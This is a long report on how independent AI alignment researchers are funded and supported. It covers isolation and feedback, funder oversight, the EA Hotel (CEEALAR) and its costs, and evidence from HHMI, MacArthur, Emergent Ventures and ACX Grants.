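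The independent researcher in London who narrowly missed jobs at DeepMind and Conjecture found it hard to develop research skills without feedback from more experienced people. Ideas developed slowly, so it was difficult to know whether to stick with one or try something else. Another independent researcher, who worked on the physics of viruses, thought the lack of oversight was a major obstacle. They wanted someone with a detached view to suggest how to approach an open-ended problem and when to change direction, rather than to check that the work got done.

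A mistake that is caught late can waste most of a grant. Suppose a researcher on a 26-week grant makes a bad assumption in the second week. A colleague who sees the work every week might notice it in the third. If no informed reader sees the work until a draft appears in the twentieth week, the researcher has lost 18 weeks instead of one and has six left to start again.

Some people try to supply the criticism themselves. One researcher who ran experiments on AI models imagined four characters, the engineer, the scientist, the manager and the outsider, and wrote up meetings between them, sometimes with GPT-4 playing the parts. The outsider had no loyalty to the project or to earlier decisions. The researcher found this fun and useful, and it may well catch a neglected priority or a careless plan. An imaginary colleague is less likely to help with something the researcher doesn't know, which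 is where a beginner most needs correcting. The researcher also suspected that people were generally more productive in groups.

Experiments usually expose mistakes faster than theory does. The researcher with the imaginary colleagues thought that people who found it hard to work without feedback would drift toward interpretability, where they could run small experiments with existing tools. If that is right, isolation may also influence which problems people choose, leaving fewer independent researchers working on the theoretical questions they were supposed to be free to study.

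### Loss of motivation

Sam, the programmer in Oxford, found it hard to keep working, and so did someone else who had set aside time for an independent alignment project. This second person was annoyed at how hard it was to find motivation and began recording how they spent almost every minute, hoping to learn why. They didn't yet know whether this would help.

Another independent researcher found working alone a bigger problem than the lack of long-term funding, and looked for collaborators partly to stay motivated. The virus researcher continued with old academic projects for a similar reason. They thought their independent work was likely to have much more impact, but it was easier to put off because nobody was waiting for it. The academic projects involved larger teams, and abandoning one felt like breaking a promise to colleagues.

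High expectations can make this worse. One person who replied to Hobbhahn had wanted to do something entirely original from the start, but lacked the background to know what was new or which parts would be difficult. They learned a lot from their mistakes, but were discouraged and put off doing more for a long time. They think beginners should expect to spend a while building skills. A supervisor might have told them so and suggested a smaller first project.

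Public attention can be an unreliable substitute for colleagues. One former independent researcher disliked seeing their weaker or less useful posts get more upvotes, and was much happier in groups where doing more good earned more respect.

People who feel motivated have little reason to write about it, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is. Some people also do better alone. Hobbhahn's own experience was great, and he thought some people excelled at independent research while others got almost nothing out of it.

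### Lack of practical help

Independent researchers have complained about proofreading, graphics, plots and problems with typesetting software. One tried hiring people to help, mostly with bad results. Another used an old laptop and then an old desktop, both of which occasionally broke, and wished they had bought better equipment much sooner. A third, who had given up a better income to work on alignment, thought being in a group would make them far more effective, because colleagues could share the routine code that every experiment needs and a reviewer could point out mistakes.

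Universities don't necessarily provide help with editing or graphics either. One former academic had never received organized support with these tasks, although co-authors and supervisors had helped with some of them. Professors are more likely to have staff for this work.

The lack of equipment and routine help is probably the easiest of the three problems to fix. A funder can add a few thousand dollars for equipment, and AI systems now do much of the routine coding and proofreading that these people described, though faster coding doesn't help a researcher judge whether an experiment was worth running.

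### What funders ask for after paying

The LTFF's managers said every grantee had to submit progress reports documenting how they had spent the money. If a grantee applied for a renewal, the managers evaluated their past work in detail. They reviewed some other grants informally, especially those that had been controversial or had turned out unusually well or badly. They thought most grants were too small to justify a full evaluation.

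Most grants weren't renewed, so most grantees never had a detailed evaluation. They included people who had found jobs and people who had produced nothing and didn't ask for more money.

*Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (2024) includes a progress report from Gabriel Mukobi, whose master's degree the fund was supporting. He reported that the grant had let him concentrate on coursework and research instead of taking part-time jobs. He had produced several new publications, and four of the six doctoral programs he applied to had accepted him. He was also graduating in March instead of June, so he wouldn't need the whole grant. The report was useful and saved the fund money, but it recorded results, and by then it was too late for anyone to help with the research.

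Progress reports can come too late to help researchers on short grants. EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, which belonged to the same organization as the LTFF, said it monitors grants by sending grantees about ten questions every six months and asking for a final report when the grant ends. This gives a grantee on an 18-month project two chances to report a problem while there is still time to fix it, but a grantee on a six-month project gets none. Of the 65 individual alignment grants counted earlier in this report, 42 ran for six months or less, so on the same schedule those researchers would not have sent a report until their grants ended.

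The LTFF had too little staff time to supervise people much more closely. In the September 2023 discussion hosted by Zhang, one manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, or roughly 2,900 working hours. Meeting 250 people for an hour a week each over six months would take 6,500 hours, more than twice that total, and the managers also had to read applications.

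By then, most applications had only one main evaluator, with a quick check by the chair. Asya Bergal's *reflections on my time on the long term future fund* lists five regular managers who left between mid-2020 and 2023. If a project took two years to show results, the manager who had understood and supported it could easily have left.

The managers also didn't systematically write down what they expected each grant to achieve. Some noted informally what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea. Oliver Habryka thought full forecasts would take too long, because a useful set for his own work on LessWrong took him five to ten hours. A colleague suggested asking only whether a named outside person would rate the grant at least 7 out of 10 a year later. That would take minutes and make it harder for either side to redefine success afterwards.

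### When a grantee produces nothing

Independent researchers who produce nothing usually face no penalty beyond losing their next grant. A funder that practices hits-based giving would find it hard to justify a harsher penalty, because it can't easily tell a good attempt that failed from six wasted months.

More of this happens in public on Manifund, where the site can show the regrantors' reasons and the applicant's own answer about how the project is most likely to fail. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, praised one organization for a particularly useful answer. When a researcher names the likely problem in advance, readers can ask about that specific problem later.

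Richardson, who worked for Manifund, reviewed a grant to Gavin Leech for an updated survey of AI safety research. Leech had offered a basic version for about $8,000 and a more ambitious one, with a polished report for policymakers, for $17,000. He published the survey but not the policy report, because Open Philanthropy had decided against funding it. The leftover money went toward the next year's edition. The survey got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as its predecessor, and one of the regrantors who had paid for it was less enthusiastic about the grant than Richardson was. Donors could read about all of this.

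EA Funds has promised regular reports on the Transformative AI Fund. These are meant to include impact assessments and explain a representative selection of grants. The launch post doesn't specify what grantees will have to report, or when.

### How this compares with a manager or supervisor

A manager or doctoral supervisor can step in while the work is going on. In Hobbhahn's typical failing project, a supervisor who met the researcher every week would hear about the first serious obstacle within days and could suggest a smaller question while most of the project's time remained. Hobbhahn also thought people working alone often give up on a bad project too late because nobody urges them to stop.

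One advantage of grants over employment is that they end automatically. Adam Gleave argued in the discussion with Bergal and colleagues that employers avoid risky hires because firing people damages morale, and internships and trial periods take up a lot of supervisors' time. A grant lets someone with an uneven record build a body of work without asking an employer to take that risk, and the funder can decline to renew it if it goes badly.

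Having a formal supervisor also doesn't guarantee good supervision. The virus researcher hadn't found academic management especially good, but had benefited from one manager at the research organization Rethink Priorities. So independent researchers should compare their situation with the supervision they could realistically get. A busy professor who reads a draft twice a year may be less useful than an informal collaborator who calls every week.

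### The case for leaving people alone

Some LTFF managers worried more about bad incentives inside established organizations, especially universities, than about isolation. An academic may choose a topic because it will produce a paper quickly, and a company's employee may avoid one that makes the company look bad. In the discussion with Bergal and colleagues, one participant thought most safety researchers should probably belong to respected institutions, but wanted a minority to be free of those pressures. They also feared that fierce competition for jobs would lead people to pursue whatever employers rewarded.

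Early funding for Jesse Hoogland's team shows the value of this freedom. In 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave the team $143,200 to explore developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside an AI model during training, particularly through sudden changes called phase transitions. Hardly anyone had applied the underlying mathematics to alignment. According to Richardson, the project would succeed if it established whether the agenda was worth pursuing, even if the answer was no. The team went on to found Timaeus and publish many papers, and Richardson thought later work had confirmed the importance of phase transitions.

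But Hoogland had more support than many independent researchers. He worked with a team, and Evan Hubinger, the main funder, had mentored him at MATS. Hubinger knew enough about his abilities to give him a lot of freedom.

Light oversight often depends on this sort of personal knowledge. In a reply to Bergal's reflections, a former LTFF manager said that managers had very little time, so they relied heavily on their networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. The former manager had become skeptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles "with relatively little supervision", especially after FTX collapsed. A funder who won't check the work has to trust the person doing it, which is easier when that person is familiar. Light oversight may therefore protect insiders' unusual ideas more than strangers'.

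The argument for freedom is about letting researchers choose their own problems and methods, which they can do and still report on their work. A page on what they tried, what failed and what they would do next doesn't push anyone toward a fashionable topic. Frequent reports could, because they favor work that shows progress every month, and a mathematical theory may not. Theorists could reasonably report less often than people who run experiments, but they should still report.

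### What might help

Shared offices mainly help with motivation and make it easier to ask someone a quick question. The researcher in London wanted to work alongside others and hold regular feedback sessions, preferably in person. Mox, a shared space in San Francisco, opened in February 2025. In its first year it hosted hundreds of members and thousands of visitors, according to a fundraising appeal by Manifund (2026). Those numbers are evidence of demand, but they don't measure whether anyone's research improved. A shared office helps researchers correct their mistakes only if someone there understands the subject and takes the time to look at their work.

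Collaborators are more likely to find mistakes in each other's work because they have to use it. Hobbhahn thought a collaboration could be anything from a short monthly call to working together every day. He warned that independent researchers would have to find collaborators themselves, because most people don't say publicly what they are working on. This favors confident people who already have contacts. Gleave would have been more enthusiastic about long-term independent work if strong communities had formed among independent researchers. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helped, but that working alone was still much worse than working for an organization.

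Mentorship has the best evidence, although it isn't very strong. Hobbhahn reported that Wentworth had supervised many MATS participants with great results, including better research skills and finished work. MATS alumni also named better skills more often than any other benefit, but many of them would probably have improved anyway. Mentorship is also scarce because it takes time that mentors could spend on research. Regrantors can provide some of it, and a draft announcement by Manifund (2025) lists feedback, introductions and mentorship among the benefits of its program. However, a regrantor with a full-time job may not have time to give this help to ten people.

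Public deadlines take little effort to set, and Hobbhahn recommended committing from the start to publishing a post that answers the research question. This should make it harder to drift for months. However, the researcher in his failing project published something before the grant ended, and the work was still unfinished. An earlier deadline for showing someone a plan or a first result would probably help more, since the researcher could still act on the response. One former independent researcher regretted not sharing drafts much sooner.

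**Publishing negative results** can save others from repeating a failed approach. It also gives the researcher something to show for the time, which may make it easier to abandon a bad idea. Hobbhahn considered "I tried the following things and nothing worked" a perfectly good post. Researchers have less reason to write one if they expect funders to hold it against them. Funders could counter this by asking for failed attempts in every final report and by renewing some people whose projects failed for instructive reasons.

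In 2020, when asked how he would spend $1 billion, Habryka suggested a more ambitious solution. He would put perhaps $100 million over ten years into LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, including payments to researchers who worked mainly on those sites, and build a system for them to evaluate each other's work. Researchers would get income and informed criticism without an employer. But insiders could again end up judging insiders, unless some reviewers came from outside.

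A much smaller version would be affordable for any fund. In 2022 the LTFF was supporting roughly 50 people at a time. A monthly one-hour call with each of them would take 600 hours a year and, at $100 an hour, cost $60,000. That is less than 2% of the $3.6 million a year needed to support 50 people at the average rate of those grants. With an hour of preparation for each call, the cost would still be below 4%. The caller would need to know the subject but have no say over grant renewal, so that researchers could admit early that something wasn't working. A fund could offer the calls to a randomly chosen half of its grantees in the first year, then ask reviewers who didn't know which grantees had been offered calls to compare the two groups' research.

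## Can low-cost shared housing support independent researchers?

Shared housing could reduce how much money independent researchers need and let them work around other people. The main example is the EA Hotel in Blackpool, a seaside resort in northern England where buildings are cheap. Greg Colbourn, who had built a 3D printing business, bought a 17-bedroom hotel there for £130,000 and opened it to guests in 2018. In January 2020 it became the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), and later registered as a charity.

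In *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*, Colbourn (2018) offered guests a room, vegan meals, cleaning, laundry and a small allowance while they studied, did research or started a project. He paid for the first year himself. He thought the services would save each guest one to two hours a day. The hotel was open to people working on any of effective altruism's main causes, not only AI safety.

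### From a simple pledge to a six-week trial

Colbourn originally wanted to screen guests very little. They would pledge to work toward doing the most good they could, but would not have to write a detailed grant application. He thought this would be fair only while few people applied, which he expected because Blackpool is less exciting than London. He was reluctant to supervise people closely because he had procrastinated through most of his own doctorate and his business had come out of that. He considered asking for a one-page progress report every three months.

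In late 2023 CEEALAR reported that it had tightened its selection criteria. CEEALAR (2024) described its ideal grantee as someone with high potential for whom a stay would make a large difference, even if they lacked experience or qualifications. Residents now come for six weeks at first and can extend their stay to a year, according to *Grantee Residency*, an undated listing. Applicants usually get a decision within two weeks, and residents pay between nothing and £900 a month. Under an earlier honor system, CEEALAR asked guests to pay the full cost of their stay if they had an income or more than two years' savings.

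Most stays are much shorter than the two years Colbourn first offered. The charity hosted 66 grantees in the year to late 2025, about 20 at a time, which suggests an average stay of about three months.

AI safety gradually became a larger part of CEEALAR's work. In 2023, between a third and a half of the guests at any time were working on it. From September to December 2024, CEEALAR focused all its outreach and events on AI safety, and for 2026 it planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10–15 people. One reader suspected that CEEALAR was making this shift because of the available funding. Its staff replied that they were following talent and opportunities, and still accepted people working on other causes.

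### What a month costs

In late 2023 CEEALAR hosted an average of 20 people and cost £12,500 a month to run, or £625 per person. The table compares this with Colbourn's original estimate and the 2026 budget, assuming 17 guests in 2018 and 20 in 2026.

| | Cost per month | Residents | Cost per resident per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colbourn's estimate, 2018 | about £8,100 | 17 | £475 |
| Late 2023 | £12,500 | 20 | £625 |
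| Budget for 2026 | £22,500 | 20 | £1,125 |

The 2026 budget includes new programs and an expansion, so it probably overstates the cost of an ordinary stay.

The 2023 figure probably understates the cost. Colbourn was running the charity without pay, and the Charity Commission's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* entry lists ten volunteers. It's also unclear whether the £12,500 included any rent. Colbourn had paid £130,000 for the hotel and another £47,000 for the building next door. At the 7% return he assumed in 2018, rent on the two buildings would add about £50 per resident per month. A director earning £40,000 a year would add about £170. Rent and the director's salary together would bring the cost to roughly £850 per resident per month.

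For comparison, Sam, the programmer in Oxford, received about £6,700 a month from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Oxford's high rents explain only part of the difference. Sam's grant also replaced a salary, while a hotel guest gets a bed and meals but very little money. Giving the guest another £500 a month in cash would raise the cost to £1,350, still about a fifth of Sam's grant.

This saves a lot of money for a researcher who is single and willing to move, but it helps little if the researcher has to support a family or keep paying rent elsewhere.

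A short stay is also a cheap way to try out a researcher. Even at the 2026 rate, six weeks costs about £1,550, while the LTFF's median upskilling grant in 2022 and early 2023 was $22,000. CEEALAR's staff see residents every day and can decide whether to extend a stay based on how the person works. A funder that has paid for six months in advance usually has to wait for a report.

### What guests went on to do

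CEEALAR compiled nearly all the published evidence about its results. The most useful numbers are in *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, where its operations manager answered a 2023 question on its Manifund page about how many successes had depended on the hotel. The manager, who knew something about roughly 200 past guests, estimated that at least half of them were still working on effective altruism's main causes, and that at least a third of those could not have started or continued without the hotel. About ten were in high-impact roles, including an engineer at DeepMind.

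On these estimates, the hotel made the difference for about 33 of the 200 guests. It cost about £5,700 a month in 2019 and £12,500 in late 2023. If its spending stayed within that range for its first five years, it spent roughly £10,000 to £23,000 for each of those 33 people. Perhaps 11 to 17 of them worked on AI safety, so for a donor who cared only about AI safety, the cost would be £20,000 to £68,000 per person.

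The one-third estimate is the least reliable number because it is the manager's guess about what would have happened to other people without the hotel, and the manager apologized for the lack of data. CEEALAR had lost touch with many alumni during the pandemic, and those it could still trace were probably more likely to have stayed in the field. If only a tenth of those still in the field had depended on the hotel, the cost would be £34,000 to £75,000 per person, before separating out AI safety.

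CEEALAR reported in late 2025 that residents were 106% more productive, or about twice as productive, as a result of their stay, apparently based on their own estimates. One former guest, Camille Berger, reported being more focused during a month there than for a long time before, and credited the quiet workspace and motivated colleagues. Those conditions plausibly helped, but guests can only guess how much they would have done at home.

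ML4Good UK, which runs intensive AI safety courses, is CEEALAR's best example of a project that might not otherwise have happened. Its two organizers, who had worked in banking and technology, met at the hotel. They received funding to start the project in October 2023. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organization, which by late 2025 had an 18-month grant to run 18 courses. The hotel probably deserves some credit, since the organizers might never have met elsewhere.

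But ML4Good trains people and doesn't do research, and there is less evidence about independent research. One guest who was moving from physics into AI safety had a paper accepted at an event on socially responsible language models, also in October 2023. Another, a former data scientist, used a stay to move into AI safety research and later worked at an MIT laboratory on a language model for studying metabolism. These examples show that some guests do research, but not how many.

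CEEALAR planned to start following up with alumni 6, 12 and 24 months after they left. The results would be more informative if CEEALAR also followed applicants it had narrowly rejected or had no room for.

### Why funders hesitated

The hotel nearly closed in its second year. In October 2019, *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5* announced that the hotel was almost out of money, and Colbourn expected to have to ask guests to pay rent or leave by December. He feared that departures would raise the cost per person and drive out more guests. Donations and late payments from residents kept the hotel open until at least February.

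The hotel was also talking to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and to EA Grants, a program run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The LTFF had not included the hotel in its spring 2019 grants. One of the fund's managers had published some thoughts on the hotel around that time, and Colbourn later admitted that the exchange had made him too optimistic about funding when he bought the building next door.

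Nicole Ross, who evaluated applications for EA Grants, gave three reasons for not funding the hotel's general costs. She was concerned about its management, including how it chose guests and projects. She also worried about conflict among people living together and about how the hotel had dealt with a staffing problem. Finally, she thought an excellent version of the hotel would have handled the press better after newspaper coverage in 2018.

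Oliver Habryka of the LTFF also thought something had gone wrong with the press. Colbourn thought this criticism was unfair because nobody had told him what he should have done differently, and said there had been no further trouble in the following year. A CEA employee replied that she had given him specific advice. Colbourn conceded that he had missed a meeting with a communications adviser while he was overwhelmed by interest in the hotel.

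Colbourn answered concerns about the risks of communal living by saying that universities house large numbers of students together. But the hotel, unlike most student halls, also decides whether its residents' work deserves funding. If a couple at the hotel separate, each may have to choose between living near the other and giving up free housing. In 2023 the operations manager was proud of the community's record and said most of the hotel's serious failures had affected staff, who often burned out.

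Some people thought these risks made the hotel a better choice for individual donors than for a grantmaker with a reputation to protect. But the people most excited about free housing often have little money to give. Colbourn hoped alumni donations would support the hotel within two to five years. In late 2025, only 16% of its budget came from sources other than institutions.

The hotel also faced more ordinary obstacles. In 2019 it wasn't yet a charity, so donations weren't tax-deductible, and one forum commenter added that it had no fundraising history and hadn't yet published its guests' results. The discussion *Why is the EA Hotel having trouble fundraising* includes a simpler explanation: funders may have considered the hotel carefully and decided that other projects were better. A CEA employee similarly said that rejection was the normal outcome for EA Grants applications and not a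 sign that the hotel had done something unusually bad.

Funders that did support the hotel have published less about their reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it more than $80,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* page. The fund was the hotel's largest donor until 2023, when it turned the charity down. In November 2023, CEEALAR warned that it might not survive. It had just over a month's money left when it received an emergency grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which had rejected it before, then paid for another full year. CEEALAR credited experienced advisers with helping it explain its value to funders.

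One potential donor, Marcus Abramovitch, wrote in 2023 that he would generally rather support the hotel than independent researchers. He was judging it on a price of $1,400 a month, nearly twice the figure CEEALAR gave elsewhere that year, and wasn't sure whether the hotel was in London.

### Blackpool and the distance from senior researchers

Blackpool is three to four hours from London by train. Austin Chen of Manifund liked the idea of the hotel, but his biggest complaint was that people in the San Francisco area couldn't easily visit. A more common criticism is that the hotel isn't in London, Oxford or Cambridge. In 2023 its operations manager pointed out that many guests came from much farther away, so moving to Blackpool brought them closer to those cities. The criticism still applies to guests who could have found a place in one of the three, but not to those who would otherwise be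 working alone in a remote town.

Distance matters most for people who still need training. In 2019, one critic argued that 15 minutes a week with a hotel manager who didn't know the subject was much less useful than the feedback people get in an ordinary job. The critic thought almost everyone at the hotel would learn more by studying or working outside the effective altruism community. A defender agreed that this was true of some guests but thought "almost everyone" went too far.

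The critic seems right about beginners who could take a good job or degree program instead. As in a shared office, other residents can't correct a mistake that none of them understands. An experienced researcher with a clear project and a mentor to call needs less help and could benefit more from a cheap, quiet room.

CEEALAR has responded by adding structure. Its 2026 plans included the new fellowship, mentors from partner organizations and regular meetings with staff. When one reader worried that the fellowship would be an inferior copy of MATS, someone at MATS welcomed the idea and offered resources. MATS accepts so few people that there is probably room for another program, if CEEALAR can find good mentors.

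Several supporters didn't want these programs to replace open-ended stays. One argued that other organizations ran plenty of fellowships, and that CEEALAR was valuable because it accepted people whose ideas might take months to show results. This supporter accepted that some residents would waste their time, but thought a few big successes could make up for this if the rooms were cheap enough. The staff agreed to keep open-ended stays, but thought funders could judge a fellowship more easily than a promise to house self-directed people.

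### Is it still operating?

Colbourn stepped down as director in 2025 to work on slowing or stopping the development of advanced AI, but remained chair of the trustees. That August, CEEALAR announced that Attila Ujvari had become its first paid, full-time director. By then it had expanded into the building next door and increased its capacity by 70%.

Its finances were still precarious in late 2025, when it had about four months' money left and needed £30,000 to repair a roof at risk of collapse. It put its full 2026 budget at £270,000 but its shortfall at £330,000, which it said was about 90% of the budget. If the shortfall and the percentage are right, the budget was closer to £370,000, or about £1,500 per resident per month. Its Manifund page had raised $3,226 toward a goal of $150,000, including donations from an earlier appeal.

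It isn't clear whether CEEALAR is still open in late 2026, or who is funding it if so. At its late-2025 rate of spending, it would have needed new money by about spring 2026. There seems to be no public announcement of a major new grant or a closure, so applicants should check that it has funding before they give up a job or a home.

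## What does funding individuals in other fields show?

Most of the evidence about alignment grants comes from people who gave or received them. Biomedical research has better evidence because some large programs fund people instead of projects, and researchers have compared the recipients with similar scientists on ordinary grants. Other programs look more like alignment grants but have measured much less of their results.

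### Long, flexible funding: the Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the scientist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it would almost certainly fail. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. It worked within four years; if it had taken much longer, he would have lost his funding. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

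Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether scientists take more of these risks when their funder tolerates failure. They compared NIH grantees with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit. NIH pays for a specified project, and the money stops if the grant isn't renewed. HHMI typically appoints a person for five years and lets them change projects. An investigator who fails a review gets two more years of funding while they look for other support.

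HHMI's first review is also lenient. About 15% of investigators lost their appointment at that point, and the number of papers they had published made no detectable difference. At the second review, 28% lost it, and output mattered. According to NIH, investigators stay for an average of 15 years and receive about $600,000 a year in direct costs, plus salary and equipment.

HHMI doesn't choose people at random, so the study needed a comparison group of scientists whom it might plausibly have chosen. Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The matching had three steps:

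1. They estimated each person's chance of appointment from their highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory.
2. They dropped four investigators whose records nobody in the other group could match, and 45 prize winners with very little chance of appointment. This left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.
3. They gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like investigators. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as someone with a 10% chance.

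They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in ability between the groups.

| Type of paper | Estimated effect of HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Among the 5% most cited in the life sciences | +55% |
| Among the 1% most cited | +97% |
| Cited less than the scientist's own previous worst | +35% |

The last row comes from a simpler comparison between the two groups. It matters because more successes alone could just mean that HHMI had picked better scientists, while people taking bigger risks would be expected to have more flops as well. The investigators also changed topics more than the prize winners did.

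The two groups' output was about the same for three years after the appointments. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years.

### Did the funding cause the difference?

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, doubts that the study can support an effect as large as 97%. Before their appointments, the investigators averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. HHMI's judges also looked closely at each nominee's work and plans, while the statistical model used a short list of facts and explained only about 16% of the variation in who was chosen.

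Ricón compares the problem to picking fund managers by their past returns. Some managers with excellent records are skilled and others have been lucky, and the records alone don't distinguish them. If HHMI's judges could spot the skilled scientists, the matched prize winners would include more of the lucky ones, whose results would later fall back toward the average. HHMI's investigators would then outperform them even if HHMI had given the investigators nothing.

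The same study also compared the changes in each group without reweighting, and by that simpler method top-1% papers increased by a little over 40%. Azoulay and colleagues preferred the larger figure because HHMI tended to appoint people just after an unusually productive period, which makes the simpler comparison unreliable. The true effect could be smaller than either estimate.

Prestige may also have raised the citation counts. Another study by Azoulay, reported in The Scientist, found that papers published just before their authors joined HHMI received 12% more citations than expected, even though the appointment can't have improved papers that already existed. This effect is too small to explain a doubling, but it shows that citations partly measure status.

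Even if the whole effect is real, it comes from a combination of long terms, freedom, expert feedback and a lot of money, and the study can't separate their effects. Per dollar, HHMI investigators published no more papers than NIH grantees did. HHMI investigators had posts at major universities or research institutes and typically led groups of 10 to 25 people. HHMI usually waited to fund them until their work was clearly distinct from their former supervisors'. Most alignment grantees, by contrast, had no laboratory, and many had never led a project.

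### What the runners-up did without the money

NIH has a similar program, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gives selected scientists five years of flexible funding. Ricón summarizes an evaluation of the 35 awards made from 2004 to 2006, in which 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by winners and several comparison groups. They rated the winners' papers well above those of matched scientists on ordinary grants and slightly below those of HHMI investigators.

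The awards looked worse when the evaluators considered cost. The same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. The Pioneer Award might still suit a funder that wants a few exceptional results, but probably not one that wants a large amount of useful work.

An earlier report on the program followed up with unsuccessful applicants. About 80% of them pursued at least part of their proposed research anyway, using other grants or working without funding, and 24% pursued all of it. A list of the winners' discoveries therefore exaggerates what the award added.

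An alignment researcher without a salary has much less to fall back on than a professor with a laboratory, so a small grant could make more difference to whether the work happens at all, even if the work is less valuable on average. This is a guess, because no alignment funder seems to have published a similar survey of rejected applicants.

### Money without conditions: the MacArthur Fellowship

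Each year, the MacArthur Foundation gives fellowships to 20–25 people in any field, all suggested by outside nominators. Anderson, in *Researchers Receiving MacArthur Fellowships Demonstrate 'Capacity To Make A Difference'*, described the terms as five years of unrestricted support and health insurance, with no required reports or projects. That is even more freedom than the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave its grantees, who had to submit progress reports.

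*Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* (Nepomuceno, Bayer and Ioannidis, 2023) studied 119 scientists who became Fellows between 2004 and 2013. It compared their papers from the award year and the two years before it with their papers from the second to fourth years after it, giving both sets equal time to collect citations.

The median Fellow published one more paper in the later period. The median change in total citations was a drop of two, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and citations per paper fell by 3.3. Fellows under 42 had a median gain of 41 citations, but this could also be due to chance.

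So there is no sign that the fellowship made these scientists' work more influential, at least within four years. But the study can't show that the money had no effect, because it had no comparison group and people tend to win awards after an unusually good period that they would struggle to repeat. A Fellow who moves to a riskier or less popular subject, as the foundation hoped, may also lose citations.

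The study also stopped counting new papers in the fourth year, about when the HHMI investigators began to pull ahead. If the fellowship worked in the same way, the study would have missed most of the effect. It also left out 29 Fellows with fewer than 100 citations, who may have had the most in common with independent researchers.

Results for other prizes differ. Nepomuceno and colleagues cite one study which found that Fields Medal winners published much less afterwards than comparable mathematicians, and another which found that Clark Medal winners published more than comparable economists. A prize can give someone time and confidence, but it can also bring more invitations and less need to prove anything.

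The MacArthur Foundation's own evaluation, *MacArthur Fellows Program* (2024), surveyed Fellows and received 415 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of these respondents, 73% had continued in the same direction and 29% had changed direction because of the fellowship (they could choose both answers). Among scientists, 41% had changed direction. Most respondents (78%) felt more confident, but some felt pressure to live up to the "genius" label, and a few had trouble raising money elsewhere.

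These answers are some evidence that people with outstanding records use unrestricted money to try new things. They can't show how a recent graduate would use six months without supervision, because the foundation looks for people who have already done exceptionally creative work.

### One person's judgment: Emergent Ventures

Emergent Ventures, a grant program at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, is closer to alignment regranting. The economist Tyler Cowen decides which applications to fund. Applicants write only 1,500 words, and in the Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*, Cowen described reading applications from piles of paper in his home. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that he consults informal advisers about promising applications before deciding.

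This simple process can handle a lot of money. According to George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is* (2021), the program had raised $60 million and funded more than 200 projects by May 2021.

Cowen called the grants "something you can win that's not about connections", and strangers can apply. But he told the American Economic Association that people, usually previous winners, recommend projects to him almost every day, and that he doesn't advertise because he would get too many applications. A winner's friends are therefore more likely than other people to hear about the program.

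Nobody seems to have published a systematic evaluation of Emergent Ventures' results. An independent website, *Emergent Ventures Winners*, lists the announced grantees, so somebody could look up what they did next. The list doesn't include rejected applicants, so it can't show whether Cowen chose better than a committee would have.

There is good evidence that committees can pick out stronger proposals in at least one field. Li and Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008. Among funded projects, a panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, even after they accounted for the applicant's previous record. The panels were judging detailed proposals in established fields. Alignment funders read shorter applications and agree less about what good work looks like, so their scores may be much less predictive.

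### ACX Grants and its follow-ups

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants with help from outside evaluators. The first round, in late 2021, received 656 applications. Alexander wrote in *ACX Grants Results* that he had turned down some projects because he couldn't find anyone qualified to judge them. *ACX Grants Results 2025* reports that a later round received 654 applications and funded 42, or about 6% of applications.

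Alexander has followed up on his grants more openly than most funders. After one year, he asked the first grantees to rate their progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning about as well as expected, and published each rating with a short summary on Astral Codex Ten. The grantees had a reason to rate themselves generously, since they had recently received money and might want more.

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* followed up with the same grantees after three years. This time Alexander published their own accounts with his comments. The table sorts the first 24 grants on his list by outcome. The categories are not his, and some of the choices are debatable.

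| Situation after three years | Grants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a goal, or runs a working service or organization | 7 | A published survey on deliberately infecting volunteers in vaccine trials |
| Still working toward the goal | 7 | A deworming drug in mid-stage clinical trials |
| Turned into a different project | 2 | Tutoring software that led to a startup |
| The original plan failed | 2 | A neuroscience study that proved too difficult |
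| No new update | 6 | A wiki on forecasting |

Counting all six grantees without an update as failures would bring the total to eight of the 24. That is probably too pessimistic, since many requests for updates went to spam folders and one of the six seems to have started a doctorate. But a good early rating doesn't guarantee later success. The first grantee on the list, who was looking for the biological targets of natural antibiotics, rated the project 8 after one year and sent no update after three years.

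Several of these cases would be hard to score under any system. The neuroscientist returned the money, so Alexander lost little and could give it to someone else. A campaign for a new voting method in Seattle lost, but the city council had responded to it by proposing a rival reform, which passed. Alexander wasn't sure whether to call this a success.

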